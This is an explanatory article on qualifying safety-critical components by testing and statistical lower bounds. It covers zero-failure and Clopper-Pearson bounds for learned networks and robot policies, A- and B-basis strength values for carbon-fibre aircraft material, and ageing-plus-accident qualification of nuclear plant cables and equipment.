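# Qualifying safety-critical AI components: worst-case testing and statistical lower bounds

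## What it means to qualify a component and to state a lower bound

Qualification means showing, by test and analysis, that a component performs its function under stated conditions before anyone uses it. Makers of aircraft structures, reactor instruments and spacecraft electronics test samples of a part under the harshest conditions it may meet, then use the results to work out the minimum performance a user should count on, at a stated level of confidence. Engineers are now trying to do the same for components that learn their behaviour from data, such as networks that find pedestrians in camera images, policies that steer robots, and guardrails, which inspect a language model's inputs or outputs and block those that break a policy.

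If engineers test a driver-assistance network on 300 scenes filmed in rain at night and it detects every pedestrian, they can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate in scenes of that kind is below 1%, provided that four assumptions hold. They cannot claim that it never fails in such scenes, because a network that fails once in 1,000 scenes would pass this test about three times in four. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty with learned components lies in the assumptions.

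### Loads, domains and frozen models

*Equipment qualification* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines qualification as generating and maintaining evidence that equipment will operate on demand in defined environmental conditions. This requires writing down the conditions, because evidence from one environment may not apply in another. It also requires keeping the evidence up to date, because a change to the equipment or its surroundings can make an old test irrelevant.

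A load is anything that strains a component, such as heat, force, vibration or radiation on hardware. For a learned component, the loads are noise, blur, sensor faults and inputs an attacker has designed to mislead it. Rain at night puts two loads on a neural network that processes camera images. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists both low light and rain among the conditions that make a visual signal ambiguous.

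A combined load is several loads acting together, or in a sequence that affects the result. NASA's *Environmental Factors*, a guide to reliable design, warns that some pairs of conditions do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, heat speeds up the penetration of moisture, and humidity worsens the damage sunlight does to organic materials. Other pairs counteract each other, as when cold slows the corrosion that salt spray causes. Engineers therefore can't predict the result of a combined test from separate tests of each load unless they know how the loads interact.

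Learned components can also pass single tests and fail the combined one. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested control policies, which turn sensor readings into actions, without looking inside them. For a policy controlling a simulated walking robot, they ran 10,000 episodes at each setting and required an upper bound on the failure rate of at most 5%. Disturbing only the robot's commands gave a bound of 3.9%, and disturbing only its sensor readings gave 3.6%, so the policy passed both tests. With both disturbances at the same strength, the bound rose to 6.9% and the policy failed. The two effects roughly added up. A component can fail a combined test without any unusual interaction between disturbances, simply because each one alone produces more than half of the allowed failure rate.

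A system's operational design domain is the written description of the conditions in which it is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, uses the term for driving automation and includes limits of weather, geography and time of day. Another glossary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature meant only for well-kept, access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather. In aviation, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls for a separate domain for the machine-learning part of a system, which developers also use to guide data collection. The 300 scenes cover a small part of such a domain.

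A model is frozen when its weights (the numbers learned in training), settings, and any prompt are fixed before the test and unchanged after it.

### Why a network is harder to qualify than a bolt

Engineers can largely list the reasons a steel bolt fails. Its strength depends on the alloy, the heat treatment, the diameter and a few kinds of flaw, and a bolt that holds at 40 kilonewtons will hold at 30. Engineers have no such assurance about a neural network. According to the National Academies, the data specify what a learned component should do, and that specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input lying between two training examples should get a response lying between theirs. This assumption can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example,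 one system for telling bears from dogs had come to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, so it could mistake a dog in the snow for a bear. Formal proof helps little because the methods that can certify a network against some kinds of disturbance do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. There is also disagreement about whether a network has a fixed property for a test to measure, as an alloy has a strength.

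### The zero-failure rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the component fails in a single trial. It passes one trial with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. A clean test is good evidence against a failure rate of $p$ if a component that bad would seldom produce one. So the tester picks a small number $\alpha$, usually 5%, as the acceptable risk of being fooled, and requires

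$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha .$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) presents this as the zero-failure case of the standard exact test for a proportion. To rule out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence, the tester divides $\ln 0.05 = -2.996$ by $\ln 0.95 = -0.0513$, gets 58.4, and rounds up to 59 trials.

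| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| one in a billion | about 3 billion |

The figure of 2,995 appears in quite different fields. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives it for software that reads financial documents, and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives it for false alarms in software that flags AI-written text. The formula uses only the count of trials, not any property of the component.

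For small $p$, the rule requires roughly $3/p$ trials at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a low failure rate therefore takes many trials, while raising the confidence adds relatively few. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of trials from 299 to 459, but moving from a 1% to a 0.1% failure rate multiplies it by ten. The rule can also reject good components. A network with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well inside a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 scenes without a miss.

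The target of one failure in a billion has a basis in industry safety standards. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the approximate failure rates that standards in several industries allow. For the most critical functions, the rate is one failure in a billion hours in aviation and one in a hundred million hours in cars. These targets apply to a whole function, and designers can meet them with less reliable parts by adding redundancy. Still, if each hour counts as one trial, direct evidence for the aviation rate would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running.

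Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, arrive at the same figure of three billion runs for a computer program, and they describe a way to reduce it for ordinary software. A solver proves that most inputs cannot cause a failure, and the tester samples only from the remainder. If the remainder makes up one input in a thousand, three million failure-free runs are enough. This method is mostly unavailable for large neural networks because the kind of proof it requires does not yet scale to them.

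### When some trials fail

If a component fails on one or two of 300 test scenes, the observed fraction of failures is the natural estimate of its failure rate, but it doesn't account for chance. The usual textbook margin of error, proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ where $\hat p$ is the observed fraction, is unreliable when failures are rare, which is when safety engineers need it. With no failures the margin is zero, even though 300 scenes without a failure don't prove that the component never fails. GS and colleagues reject this method for failure rates near zero and use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead.

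The bound extends the reasoning of the zero-failure rule. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the tester looks for the failure rate $U$ at which a result this good or better would have had a probability of exactly $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,U^{j}(1-U)^{n-j}=\alpha .$$

At any failure rate above $U$, so good a result would be rarer still. When $k=0$ only one term of the sum survives, and $U = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$, which is the zero-failure rule again. For larger $k$ there is no such short formula, but statistical software returns $U$ directly, as the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. One minus $U$ is the lower confidence bound on reliability. (For a measured quantity such as strength, engineers use a tolerance bound, a value that a stated share of the population exceeds with stated confidence.)

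| Failures in 300 scenes | Observed failure rate | Upper bound on failure rate, 95% | Lower bound on reliability, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% | 99.01% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% | 98.43% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 2.56% | 97.44% |

A single miss raises the engineers' upper bound on the failure rate from just under 1% to more than 1.5%. To show a rate below 1% despite one miss, they would have had to plan for 473 scenes. GS and colleagues give similar figures for a looser requirement, a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence: 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one does, 132 if three do, and 2,275 if a hundred do, which is an observed rate of 4.4%. The closer a component's true rate is to the limit, the more trials it takes to show which side it is on.

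### What "95% confidence" means

The percentage describes the procedure, not the network. If the engineers repeated the test many times, each time computing a bound from 300 fresh scenes, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rate. The engineers cannot tell whether any particular bound is.

The 95% figure describes how reliably the test procedure avoids false claims. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* rules out reading it as the probability that this particular network fails less than 1% of the time. Suppose a supplier submits 100 networks, each with a failure rate of exactly 1%, and each is tested on 299 scenes. About five will get through without a miss and be declared "below 1%". All five claims are false, although the procedure erred no more often than it was supposed to. To work out the probability that a network that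 passed is good, a buyer would also need to know what share of the supplier's networks were good before testing.

The bound also does not rule out failures in use. A network with a true failure rate of 0.9% satisfies the claim, and it will fail in about nine of every 1,000 rainy night scenes.

Confidence that every bound holds also falls as testers make more claims. If nine loads are tested independently, each with a 95% bound, there is up to a 37% chance that at least one bound is too low. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\alpha$ by the number of claims, and GS and colleagues apply it across their noise settings. With nine loads, the correction raises the number of clean scenes each load needs to support a 1% limit from 299 to 517.

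### The four assumptions

The lower bound is valid if the trials are independent, the scenes come from the conditions of use, the model is frozen, and the engineers fix the pass rule in advance. Any of these assumptions can fail without it showing in the final number, so a bound is useful only as part of a certificate that also records the confidence level, the assumptions, the conditions sampled and the model version.

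Independence is easy to lose when data come from recordings. Suppose the 300 scenes are frames from ten night drives, thirty from each. A raindrop on the lens or a badly lit street affects all thirty frames from that drive. In the extreme case, where the frames of each drive either all pass or all fail, the engineers have in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. The problem is easier to manage in simulation, where GS and colleagues reset the simulator and draw fresh noise for every episode.

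Sampling from the conditions of use matters because average accuracy depends on the mix of inputs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while a colleague with the proportions reversed reports 86%. Both counted correctly, but Germany has roughly three dogs to every four cats, so the true figure there is 90.7%. A mismatch between the inputs or outcomes in the test and those in use is called distribution shift. The National Academies describe a common case in which a medical imaging system works at a university hospital but does worse at a hospital with different patients.

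Worst-case testing deliberately departs from the everyday mix of conditions. The 300 scenes contain far more rain and darkness than ordinary driving does, so their bound applies only to rain at night. Even within rain at night, the sample has to contain drizzle on lit streets and downpours on unlit ones in about the proportions that drivers meet. Extending the bound to milder weather requires assuming that milder conditions are easier. Hardware engineers rely on this assumption when they add margin, meaning extra severity or strength to cover unquantified uncertainty. The assumption is plausible for a camera network but not guaranteed. A second policy that GS and colleagues tried on the walking robot, though unfit for use either way, failed in 81% of undisturbed episodes but in only 74% when they disturbed both its sensors and its commands.

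Keeping a model frozen is harder than it sounds, because the natural response to a failure is to fix it. Suppose the network misses three pedestrians in the 300 scenes, which gives a bound of 2.56%. The team adds those three scenes to the training data, retrains, runs the same 300 again, sees no misses and reports a bound of 0.99%. That bound is invalid, because three of the test scenes were also training examples, and the team picked them because the old network had failed on them. To get a valid bound for the new network, the team has to test it on fresh scenes.

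The pass rule must define failure before testing begins. The policy that failed in 81% of undisturbed episodes failed at the walking task in only 1.6% of those episodes, and nearly all the other failures were breaches of the safety limit. A tester who chose the criterion afterwards could have counted only walking failures and passed the policy under a 5% limit on the failure rate.

It also has to specify when the test ends. Suppose the engineers plan 299 scenes and see one miss. One miss in 473 also gives a bound below 1%, so they run another 174 scenes and pass the network if there are no more misses. If the network's true failure rate is exactly 1%, this second chance raises the risk of a false pass from 5% to 7.6%, and a third chance, at two misses in 628, raises it to 9.3%. GS and colleagues come close to recommending this when they suggest enlarging the sample only while early results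 leave certification possible, though their own results come from a fixed 10,000 episodes per setting. Testers who want to monitor results as they arrive need a confidence sequence, a bound that stays valid whenever they stop. Ray and Thakkar use one and say it requires a small multiple of the fixed-size sample.

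## Aircraft composites: strength values set by a statistical lower bound

The strength of a carbon-fibre part varies from piece to piece, so an aircraft designer needs a strength value that nearly every piece will exceed. For transport aircraft, which include airliners, the US regulation 14 CFR 25.613 governs how to choose it. eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* gives the current text. Designers must derive strength values statistically, from tests of material that meets an approved specification. If one member carries the load and its failure would make the component lose its structural integrity, 99% of the material must reach the design value, with 95% confidence. If other members would safely take over the load, 90% is enough, again with 95% confidence. The rule dates from 1964, and FAA's *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values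 for Transport Airplanes* (2003), which the US Federal Aviation Administration drew up with its European counterparts, put it in its present form.

Engineers call the 99% figure an A-basis value and the 90% figure a B-basis value. *Statistical Methods*, a chapter of the US military's composites handbook, MIL-HDBK-17-1F, defines an A-basis value as a 95% lower confidence bound on the first percentile of strength and a B-basis value as the same bound on the tenth percentile, which makes both of them tolerance bounds.

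If engineers assume nothing about how strengths are distributed, they need to break 299 specimens to set an A-basis value, which is the strength of the weakest specimen. A B-basis value requires 29 specimens. The A-basis count is the same as for the camera network because both follow from the zero-failure rule. Breaking 299 specimens for every property at every temperature would cost too much, so engineers record the stress at which each specimen breaks, which gives more information than a pass or a fail, and assume that the strengths follow a known distribution, usually the normal distribution.

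### The tolerance factor

Under the normal assumption, the design value is

$$\text{basis value} = \bar{x} - k\,s ,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the sample, $s$ is its standard deviation and $k$ is the tolerance factor. If engineers knew the true mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the material, $k$ would be 2.326 for the first percentile and 1.282 for the tenth. They have only estimates, so $k$ must be large enough that the bound falls at or below the true percentile in 95% of repeated tests. Writing $z$ for 2.326 or 1.282, the condition is

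$$P\left(\bar{x}-k\,s \le \mu - z\sigma\right)=0.95 .$$

The event in the brackets is the same as $\sqrt{n}\,(\bar{x}-\mu+z\sigma)/s \le k\sqrt{n}$, and the quantity on the left of this second inequality follows a known distribution, the noncentral $t$, with $n-1$ degrees of freedom and noncentrality $z\sqrt{n}$. So $k$ is the 95th percentile of that distribution divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For 16 or more specimens, engineers can use two approximations:

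$$k_B \approx 1.282+e^{\,0.958-0.520\ln n+3.19/n}, \qquad k_A \approx 2.326+e^{\,1.34-0.522\ln n+3.87/n}.$$

Suppose 30 specimens have a mean strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. The formulas give $k_B = 1.776$ and $k_A = 3.062$, so the B-basis value is 91.1 and the A-basis value is 84.7. Clarkson (2011), in *Hexcel 8552 IM7 Unidirectional Prepreg 190 gsm & 35%RC Qualification Statistical Analysis*, tabulates these factors for up to 15 specimens. At 15, just outside their intended range, the formulas give $k_B = 2.071$ and $k_A = 3.528$, close to the table's 2.069 and 3.520.

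The next table applies the factors to the same mean and standard deviation, with Clarkson's figures for the small samples.

| Specimens | $k_B$ | B-basis value | $k_A$ | A-basis value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.581 | −2.9 | 37.094 | −85.5 |
| 3 | 6.157 | 69.2 | 10.553 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 3.408 | 83.0 | 5.741 | 71.3 |
| 10 | 2.355 | 88.2 | 3.981 | 80.1 |
| 15 | 2.069 | 89.7 | 3.520 | 82.4 |
| 30 | 1.776 | 91.1 | 3.062 | 84.7 |
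| Unlimited | 1.282 | 93.6 | 2.326 | 88.4 |

With two specimens, the calculated lower bound on strength is negative and gives no usable information, mainly because a handful of specimens is too few to estimate the spread well. With 30 specimens, the finite sample size lowers the A-basis value by 3.7 points, much less than the scatter of the material itself does.

Testing 30 specimens instead of 299 depends on the assumption that strength is normally distributed. On average, fewer than one specimen in a sample of 30 will come from the weakest 1% of the material, so the testers have almost no data in the part of the distribution that the A-basis value describes. They test whether the sample looks normal, but 30 specimens can't reveal much about the shape of the extreme tail.

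### The values for one carbon-fibre tape

*Toray 3960 T1100GC 24K 71E Unidirectional Prepreg at 192 gsm & 33.5%* (Chavez-Salas and Castillo, 2025) analyses the public qualification data for a tape of parallel carbon fibres in uncured resin. Manufacturers stack layers of the tape and cure them into solid laminates. The testers broke specimens at −65°F (−54°C), 70°F, 180°F and 250°F (121°C), and repeated the two hot tests on specimens that had absorbed moisture. For most single-layer properties, they used three batches and 18 or 19 specimens in the cold, and five batches and about 60 specimens in each other condition. The composites handbook requires at least five batches and 55 specimens for an A-basis value, and at least three batches and 18 specimens for a B-basis value.

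The analysts calculated these recommended values for compression along the fibres from tests on laminates with crossed layers. The values are in ksi, or thousands of pounds per square inch. One ksi is about 6.9 megapascals.

| Condition | Batches | Specimens | Mean (ksi) | B-basis value | A-basis value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −65°F | 3 | 18 | 313.9 | 276.7 | none |
| 70°F | 5 | 60 | 298.9 | 262.7 | 237.3 |
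| 180°F | 5 | 60 | 284.6 | 257.2 | 236.7 |
| 250°F | 5 | 67 | 272.7 | 231.5 | 202.8 |
| 180°F, wet | 5 | 60 | 273.8 | 246.2 | 225.6 |
| 250°F, wet | 5 | 58 | 199.5 | 175.2 | 157.2 |

A designer whose part must work in hot, wet conditions can use a strength of 157.2 ksi, about half the mean at room temperature. Most of the difference comes from the environment, which lowers the mean from 298.9 to 199.5 ksi. Ordinary scatter accounts for another 32.8 ksi, the distance from the mean to the estimated first percentile. Having only 58 specimens lowers the value by a further 6.9 ksi.

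The last 2.6 ksi is a margin for variation that the qualification batches may not show. Manufacturers usually make these batches within two or three weeks, sometimes from shared raw ingredients, so they vary less than batches made over years of production. Analysts therefore raise the measured scatter whenever it is below 8% of the mean, and never use less than 6%. Here they raised it from 7.1% to 7.5%. The practice is meant to last only until 8 to 15 production batches have shown the real variation.

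To check for outliers, the testers also calculated how many standard deviations the specimen furthest from the mean was from it, and compared the result with a limit that depends on the sample size. In the hot, wet compression group, the weakest specimen broke at 152.7 ksi, 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, against a limit of about 3.2. They found no cause and kept it in the data. This follows the advice in *Material Qualification and Equivalency for Polymer Matrix Composite Material Systems* (Tomblin, Ng and Raju, 2001), a plan written for the FAA. Engineers may discard a result if there is physical evidence against it, such as the specimen slipping in the grips. Without such evidence, they should generally keep a low outlier but delete a high one that is clearly beyond what the material can do. Errors made under this policy mostly lower the design value.

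The 152.7 ksi specimen is weaker than the A-basis value. Up to 1% of the material may be, but the result is a slight hint that the lower tail is fatter than a normal distribution's.

Chavez-Salas and Castillo recommend 49 A-basis values for single-layer properties. The regulation makes no correction for the number of values, so about two or three of the 49 would be too high if every assumption held exactly and nobody added margin. Margins and safety factors have to cover that risk.

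### When batches differ

Specimens from one batch, like frames from one night drive, may not be independent, because slightly weak resin weakens every specimen in the batch. Analysts test whether the batches could have come from a single population. If not, they have to raise the tolerance factor. If the batches were identical, the A-basis factor would be about 2.81, the value for 60 independent specimens. If all of the variation lay between batches, the 60 specimens would count as only five measurements, and the factor would be 5.74. The analysts use analysis of variance to choose a factor between these extremes according to how much the batches differ.

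Correcting for differences between batches can change the result a lot. For compression at room temperature, treating the 60 specimens as independent would have given an A-basis value of 261 ksi, and allowing for the batches gave 237 ksi. For tension across the fibres in the cold, with only three batches and inconsistent results between them, the mean was 9.2 ksi and the A-basis estimate was zero, a figure Chavez-Salas and Castillo don't recommend using. MIL-HDBK-17-1F accordingly advises testers to add batches rather than specimens per batch.

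Batch variation can change which condition is the worst. Mean tensile strength across the fibres was 5.3 ksi at 180°F wet and 3.6 ksi at 250°F wet. But the batches varied much more at 180°F, so the A-basis value was lower there, at 1.6 ksi against 2.2 ksi at 250°F. A tester who ran only the condition with the lowest average strength would have reported too high a minimum.

### Knowing which condition is worst

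Heat and moisture interact in this material. Moisture lowered the mean compressive strength by 11 ksi at 180°F and by 73 ksi at 250°F. The resin holds the fibres straight under compression, but it softens above its glass transition temperature, which moisture lowers. Tomblin and colleagues therefore advise keeping the highest operating temperature at least 50°F below the glass transition temperature of the wet material.

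They also let designers interpolate between tested temperatures, but not extrapolate to higher ones without more tests, because strength can drop unexpectedly. If the Toray tests had stopped at 180°F, a linear extrapolation would have overestimated the mean strength at 250°F by a third. The method that Tomblin and colleagues give for estimating wet strength at room temperature yields 288 ksi, and the measured mean at 180°F wet was 274 ksi. A straight line through these points predicts 265 ksi at 250°F, but the measured mean was 199.5 ksi.

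The worst condition depends on the property being tested, and it isn't always hot and wet. In tension, a balanced laminate with a drilled hole had a mean strength of 87 ksi at −65°F and 118 ksi at 250°F wet. In compression, the same laminate's strength fell from 49 ksi at room temperature to 36 ksi when hot and wet. Engineers can explain such differences by whether the fibres or the resin control the failure. This helps them narrow down the conditions to test, but the testers still ran all six for the single-layer properties.

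Engineers can also supplement a small sample with data from physically similar conditions. In an example by Tomblin and colleagues, 60 compression specimens are tested across four environments. The analysts divide each strength by the mean for its environment, pool the results, and calculate a single standard deviation, 6.5% of the mean. The 18 hot, dry specimens alone had a scatter of 9.6%. Pooling raises that group's B-basis value from about 64 ksi to 69.5 ksi. The higher value is justified if the true scatter is the same in every environment and the group's extra variation was due to chance. Engineers are supposed to test for this before pooling.

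### Carrying the value to new material

The values for the Toray tape apply only to tape that a manufacturer buys under a particular material specification, which controls the fibre, the resin and the production process. Chavez-Salas and Castillo tell aircraft companies and regulators to assume that the data do not apply to anything else. The specification makes it reasonable to treat next year's tape as a draw from the population that the testers sampled.

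A factory that wants to use the published values has to show that it can reproduce the original properties, but it doesn't have to repeat the whole programme. Under the plan of Tomblin and colleagues, it can make panels from a single batch in at least two separate cures, then break eight compression specimens at room temperature and eight when hot and wet, along with smaller sets for other properties. The factory fails if the average or the weakest specimen is too low. The procedure covers a new site, a new manufacturer or a small change in the process, but not a different fibre or resin. Tomblin and colleagues also recommend acceptance tests on incoming material to catch large deviations in a lot.

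A test of eight specimens will usually miss a small decline. The earlier material has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. If a new factory's true mean were 98, a test on the average alone, with a 5% risk of rejecting good material, would pass the factory about seven times in ten. Equivalence testing guards against serious mistakes, but process control and continued sampling are needed to guard against slow drift.

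The original evidence can change too. A 2019 revision of the Hexcel analysis, which Clarkson first issued eight years earlier, withdrew one set of impact results because of a testing anomaly and removed data from another set because the specimens' layers were arranged incorrectly.

### From coupons to full structures

All of these values come from coupons, which are specimens small enough to break by the dozen. Manufacturers then test laminates, then elements such as joints, then components, and finally a complete structure. They test fewer specimens at each step because the specimens become more expensive. The Toray programme broke about 60 specimens per condition for most single-layer properties but only about 30 for laminates, which is too few for an A-basis value under the handbook's rules. In the final step, a manufacturer may break just one complete wing.

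Tests of a few wings support only weak statistical claims. One wing gives no estimate of scatter, so no tolerance factor can be calculated, and for two wings the A-basis factor is 37. Counting passes and failures is no better. If one wing is tested and survives, the zero-failure rule shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 95% of such wings would fail. If three are tested and all survive, that limit falls to 63%.

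A full-scale test therefore can't establish a 99% bound. Engineers use it to check the calculations that predict the strength of the structure from coupon values, and to find kinds of failure that flat coupons don't show. For example, when a load straightens a curved laminate, it pulls the layers apart. In the Toray tests at room temperature, the strength in that direction had a scatter of 17% and a B-basis value of half the mean. Tomblin and colleagues warn that even material that passes an equivalence test may behave differently in larger parts, because complicated shapes are harder to make well. The 99% and 95% in the regulation describe the material, and nobody has put a percentage on confidence in the wing, which also depends on engineering analysis.

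In *Cost Effective Computational Approach for Generation of Polymeric Composite Material Allowables*, Abumeri, Abdi and colleagues propose replacing some laminate tests with simulation. They adjust a computer model of fibre, resin and manufacturing variation until it reproduces the scatter in single-layer tests, then use it to generate 55 or 75 virtual laminate specimens. In one case, they compared 55 simulated specimens with 18 to 24 real ones for several properties. The average strengths agreed well for three properties. For two others, the first predictions were 5.5% and 6.3% too low, and they updated the simulation with the test data.

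The method could save a lot of money, but simulating specimens does not enlarge the real sample. Abumeri and colleagues offer the option of entering simulated specimens into the handbook's statistical program in place of real ones. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the A-basis value is 83.1 for 18 specimens and 85.8 for 55. If the model's scatter comes from 18 real specimens, simulating 55 would raise the A-basis value by 2.7 without any new evidence.

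### Testing every item

The regulation also lets a manufacturer avoid much of this inference. Under its "premium selection" clause, designers may use higher strength values if the manufacturer tests a specimen of each item before use and shows that the item is at least as strong as the design assumes. For the material with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, a designer could use 95 instead of the A-basis value of 84.7, but the manufacturer would then have to reject about 16% of the items.

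The bound on the population matters less here because there is direct evidence about each item. But a strength test destroys the specimen, so every item needs a spare piece for testing, and the manufacturer has to assume that the piece is as strong as the item it came from.

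## Nuclear plant equipment: testing under ageing and accident conditions together

An electric cable inside a reactor's containment building may spend 40 years in heat and low-level radiation before anyone needs it in an emergency. If a coolant pipe then breaks, the cable has to keep working in hot, high-pressure steam and much stronger radiation. Engineers can't wait 40 years to find out whether it will, so they age a few specimens artificially and then put them through a simulated accident.

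The main worry is that an accident will disable several pieces of equipment at once. *Environmental Qualification of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment* (2007), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plan for reviewing licence applications, says this kind of testing is meant to prevent such common-cause failures. If two components each fail independently once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. But steam that ruins one pressure sensor will probably ruin the identical backup beside it, so the backup adds almost no protection.

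### What the rule requires

*Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 50.49) sets the US requirements. It applies to electric equipment that must work during or after the accidents a plant is designed to withstand, other equipment whose failure could interfere with that equipment, and some monitoring instruments.

| Condition | What a qualification programme must take into account |
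|---|---|
| Temperature and pressure | How both change over time, at the equipment's location, in the most severe accident in which it must work |
| Humidity | Humidity during accidents |
| Chemicals | Sprays at least as harsh as the worst mode of plant operation produces |
| Radiation | The dose over the equipment's installed life plus the dose from the most severe accident, including effects of dose rate |
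| Ageing | All significant deterioration up to the end of the equipment's installed life |
| Submergence | Flooding, if water could cover the equipment |
| Synergistic effects | Interactions between conditions, where engineers believe they matter |
| Margins | Extra severity for unquantified uncertainty, such as production variation and instrument error |

Separate requirements cover earthquakes. If engineers can't age a specimen to the end of its installed life, they may age it to a shorter "designated life". When that period ends, the plant must replace or refurbish the equipment unless it can show that the equipment has more life left.

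Engineers may test an identical item, test a similar one and argue from the similarity, rely on operating experience, or combine analysis with partial test data. The rule sets no sample size or confidence level, unlike the aircraft regulation with its 99% and 95% figures.

### One test programme, step by step

The usual order for a cable is heat, then radiation, then steam. Heat speeds up the reactions that make insulation brittle, and engineers normally assume that the speed follows the Arrhenius equation. A time $t_a$ in an oven at temperature $T_a$ then represents a time $t_s$ in service at temperature $T_s$:

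$$t_s = t_a\,\exp\!\left[\frac{E_a}{k_B}\left(\frac{1}{T_s}-\frac{1}{T_a}\right)\right].$$

The temperatures are in kelvin, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, and $E_a$ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction depends on temperature. In *The Effect of LOCA Simulation Procedures*, a study of loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs), Bustard (1983) assumed an activation energy of 1.04 electronvolts and a plant temperature of 55°C. One of his ageing procedures kept samples at 120°C for 28 days. Each day in the oven is equivalent to 437 days in the plant, so the 28 days represent about 34 years, near his target of 40.

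The result is very sensitive to the activation energy. If the true value were 0.9, the same 28 days would represent only 15 years. The value can also change with temperature. *Addressing Expanded Materials Degradation Assessment (EMDA) Knowledge Gaps* (Fifield, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a review for the NRC, shows a cable plastic whose activation energy changed at 124°C. If the activation energy is lower at plant temperatures than in the oven, the calculation overstates the cable's life.

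Some evidence suggests that ageing tests err on the safe side. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Assessment of Environmental Qualification Practices and Condition Monitoring Techniques* (2001) compared artificially aged cable with cable from nuclear plants. In all six comparisons, the artificially aged material stretched less before breaking, a sign of greater deterioration.

The next step is radiation. The 1974 industry standard for cables specified an ageing dose of 50 megarads, delivered at less than 1 megarad an hour, so a laboratory could give the dose meant to represent 40 years of service in a little over two days. Fifield and colleagues estimate that this is roughly 100 times the dose cables receive in service. The accident dose is added to the ageing dose, and one qualification document they reviewed used 150 megarads for it.

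The general equipment standard from the same year also suggests vibrating equipment before the simulated accident. This matters more for a valve actuator, the motor and gearbox that open or close a valve. Engineers shake the aged actuator to reproduce plant vibration and an earthquake, then expose it to steam. Heat and radiation can harden a seal, shaking can crack it, and steam can enter through the crack. A new actuator might pass each test separately without showing this failure.

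Finally, the specimens go into a steam chamber. Bustard's steam exposure lasted 21 days, and Brookhaven's tests also included a chemical spray. The equipment usually carries current throughout. Raychem, a maker of connection kits for motors inside containment, ran its specimens at 25 amps and 1,000 volts during the simulated accident.

### Margins and the pass mark

The 1974 equipment standard, IEEE 323, suggests adding 15°F (8°C) to the peak accident temperature and 10% to the pressure, the accident radiation dose and the earthquake acceleration. NRC's 1984 guide, *Environmental Qualification of Certain Electric Equipment Important to Safety*, accepts the standard's margins except those for time. Under the guide, equipment needed only in the first ten hours of an accident should generally last at least an hour longer than the accident analysis assumes. Engineers add these margins to any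 caution already built into the estimate of the accident, unless they can quantify that caution and show that it contains enough margin.

To pass, equipment must perform its safety function. Under the NRC guide, testers should check this before, during and after the exposure, and monitor continuously for momentary failures, such as a relay contact that briefly opens. In a final test, engineers bend cables around a cylinder, submerge them and apply a high voltage. The Raychem kits had to withstand 3,600 volts for five minutes.

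According to Brookhaven, a cable could typically qualify even if some specimens failed, as long as one passed the final test and engineers attributed all other anomalies to something other than general deterioration of the insulation. If a type of cable fails half the time, and engineers test three specimens and can always attribute failures to other causes, the cable would qualify seven times out of eight. Brookhaven recommended that the standards specify how many specimens to test, how many may fail and what confidence level to require.

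A plant can also extend a cable's qualified life without testing it again. EPRI's *X.E1 (NUREG-2191 R0)*, the power industry research institute's copy of NRC guidance on ageing, describes how operators can do this by showing that the original assumptions were too pessimistic. In Bustard's example, if measurements showed a plant temperature of 50°C instead of 55°C, the same 28 days in the oven would represent 59 years instead of 34. Under the guidance, operators must preserve adequate margin and look for hot spots, because a cable near an uninsulated pipe may age much faster than one at the average temperature.

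### When the order or rate of exposure changes the result

Real accidents apply steam and radiation together, but tests are easier to run with one after the other. Bustard compared the two approaches on commercial cables insulated with ethylene-propylene rubber. One set went through heat, radiation and steam in sequence. Others went through heat and radiation together, then steam and radiation together.

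One three-conductor cable leaked about 1 milliamp at 600 volts after the sequential test and several hundred milliamps after the simultaneous tests. Bustard repeated the simultaneous test to check a surprising result, and by the end of the repeat, bare copper was visible. Bustard tested only a few specimens, but the cable had already met the 1974 standard, which allowed sequential testing.

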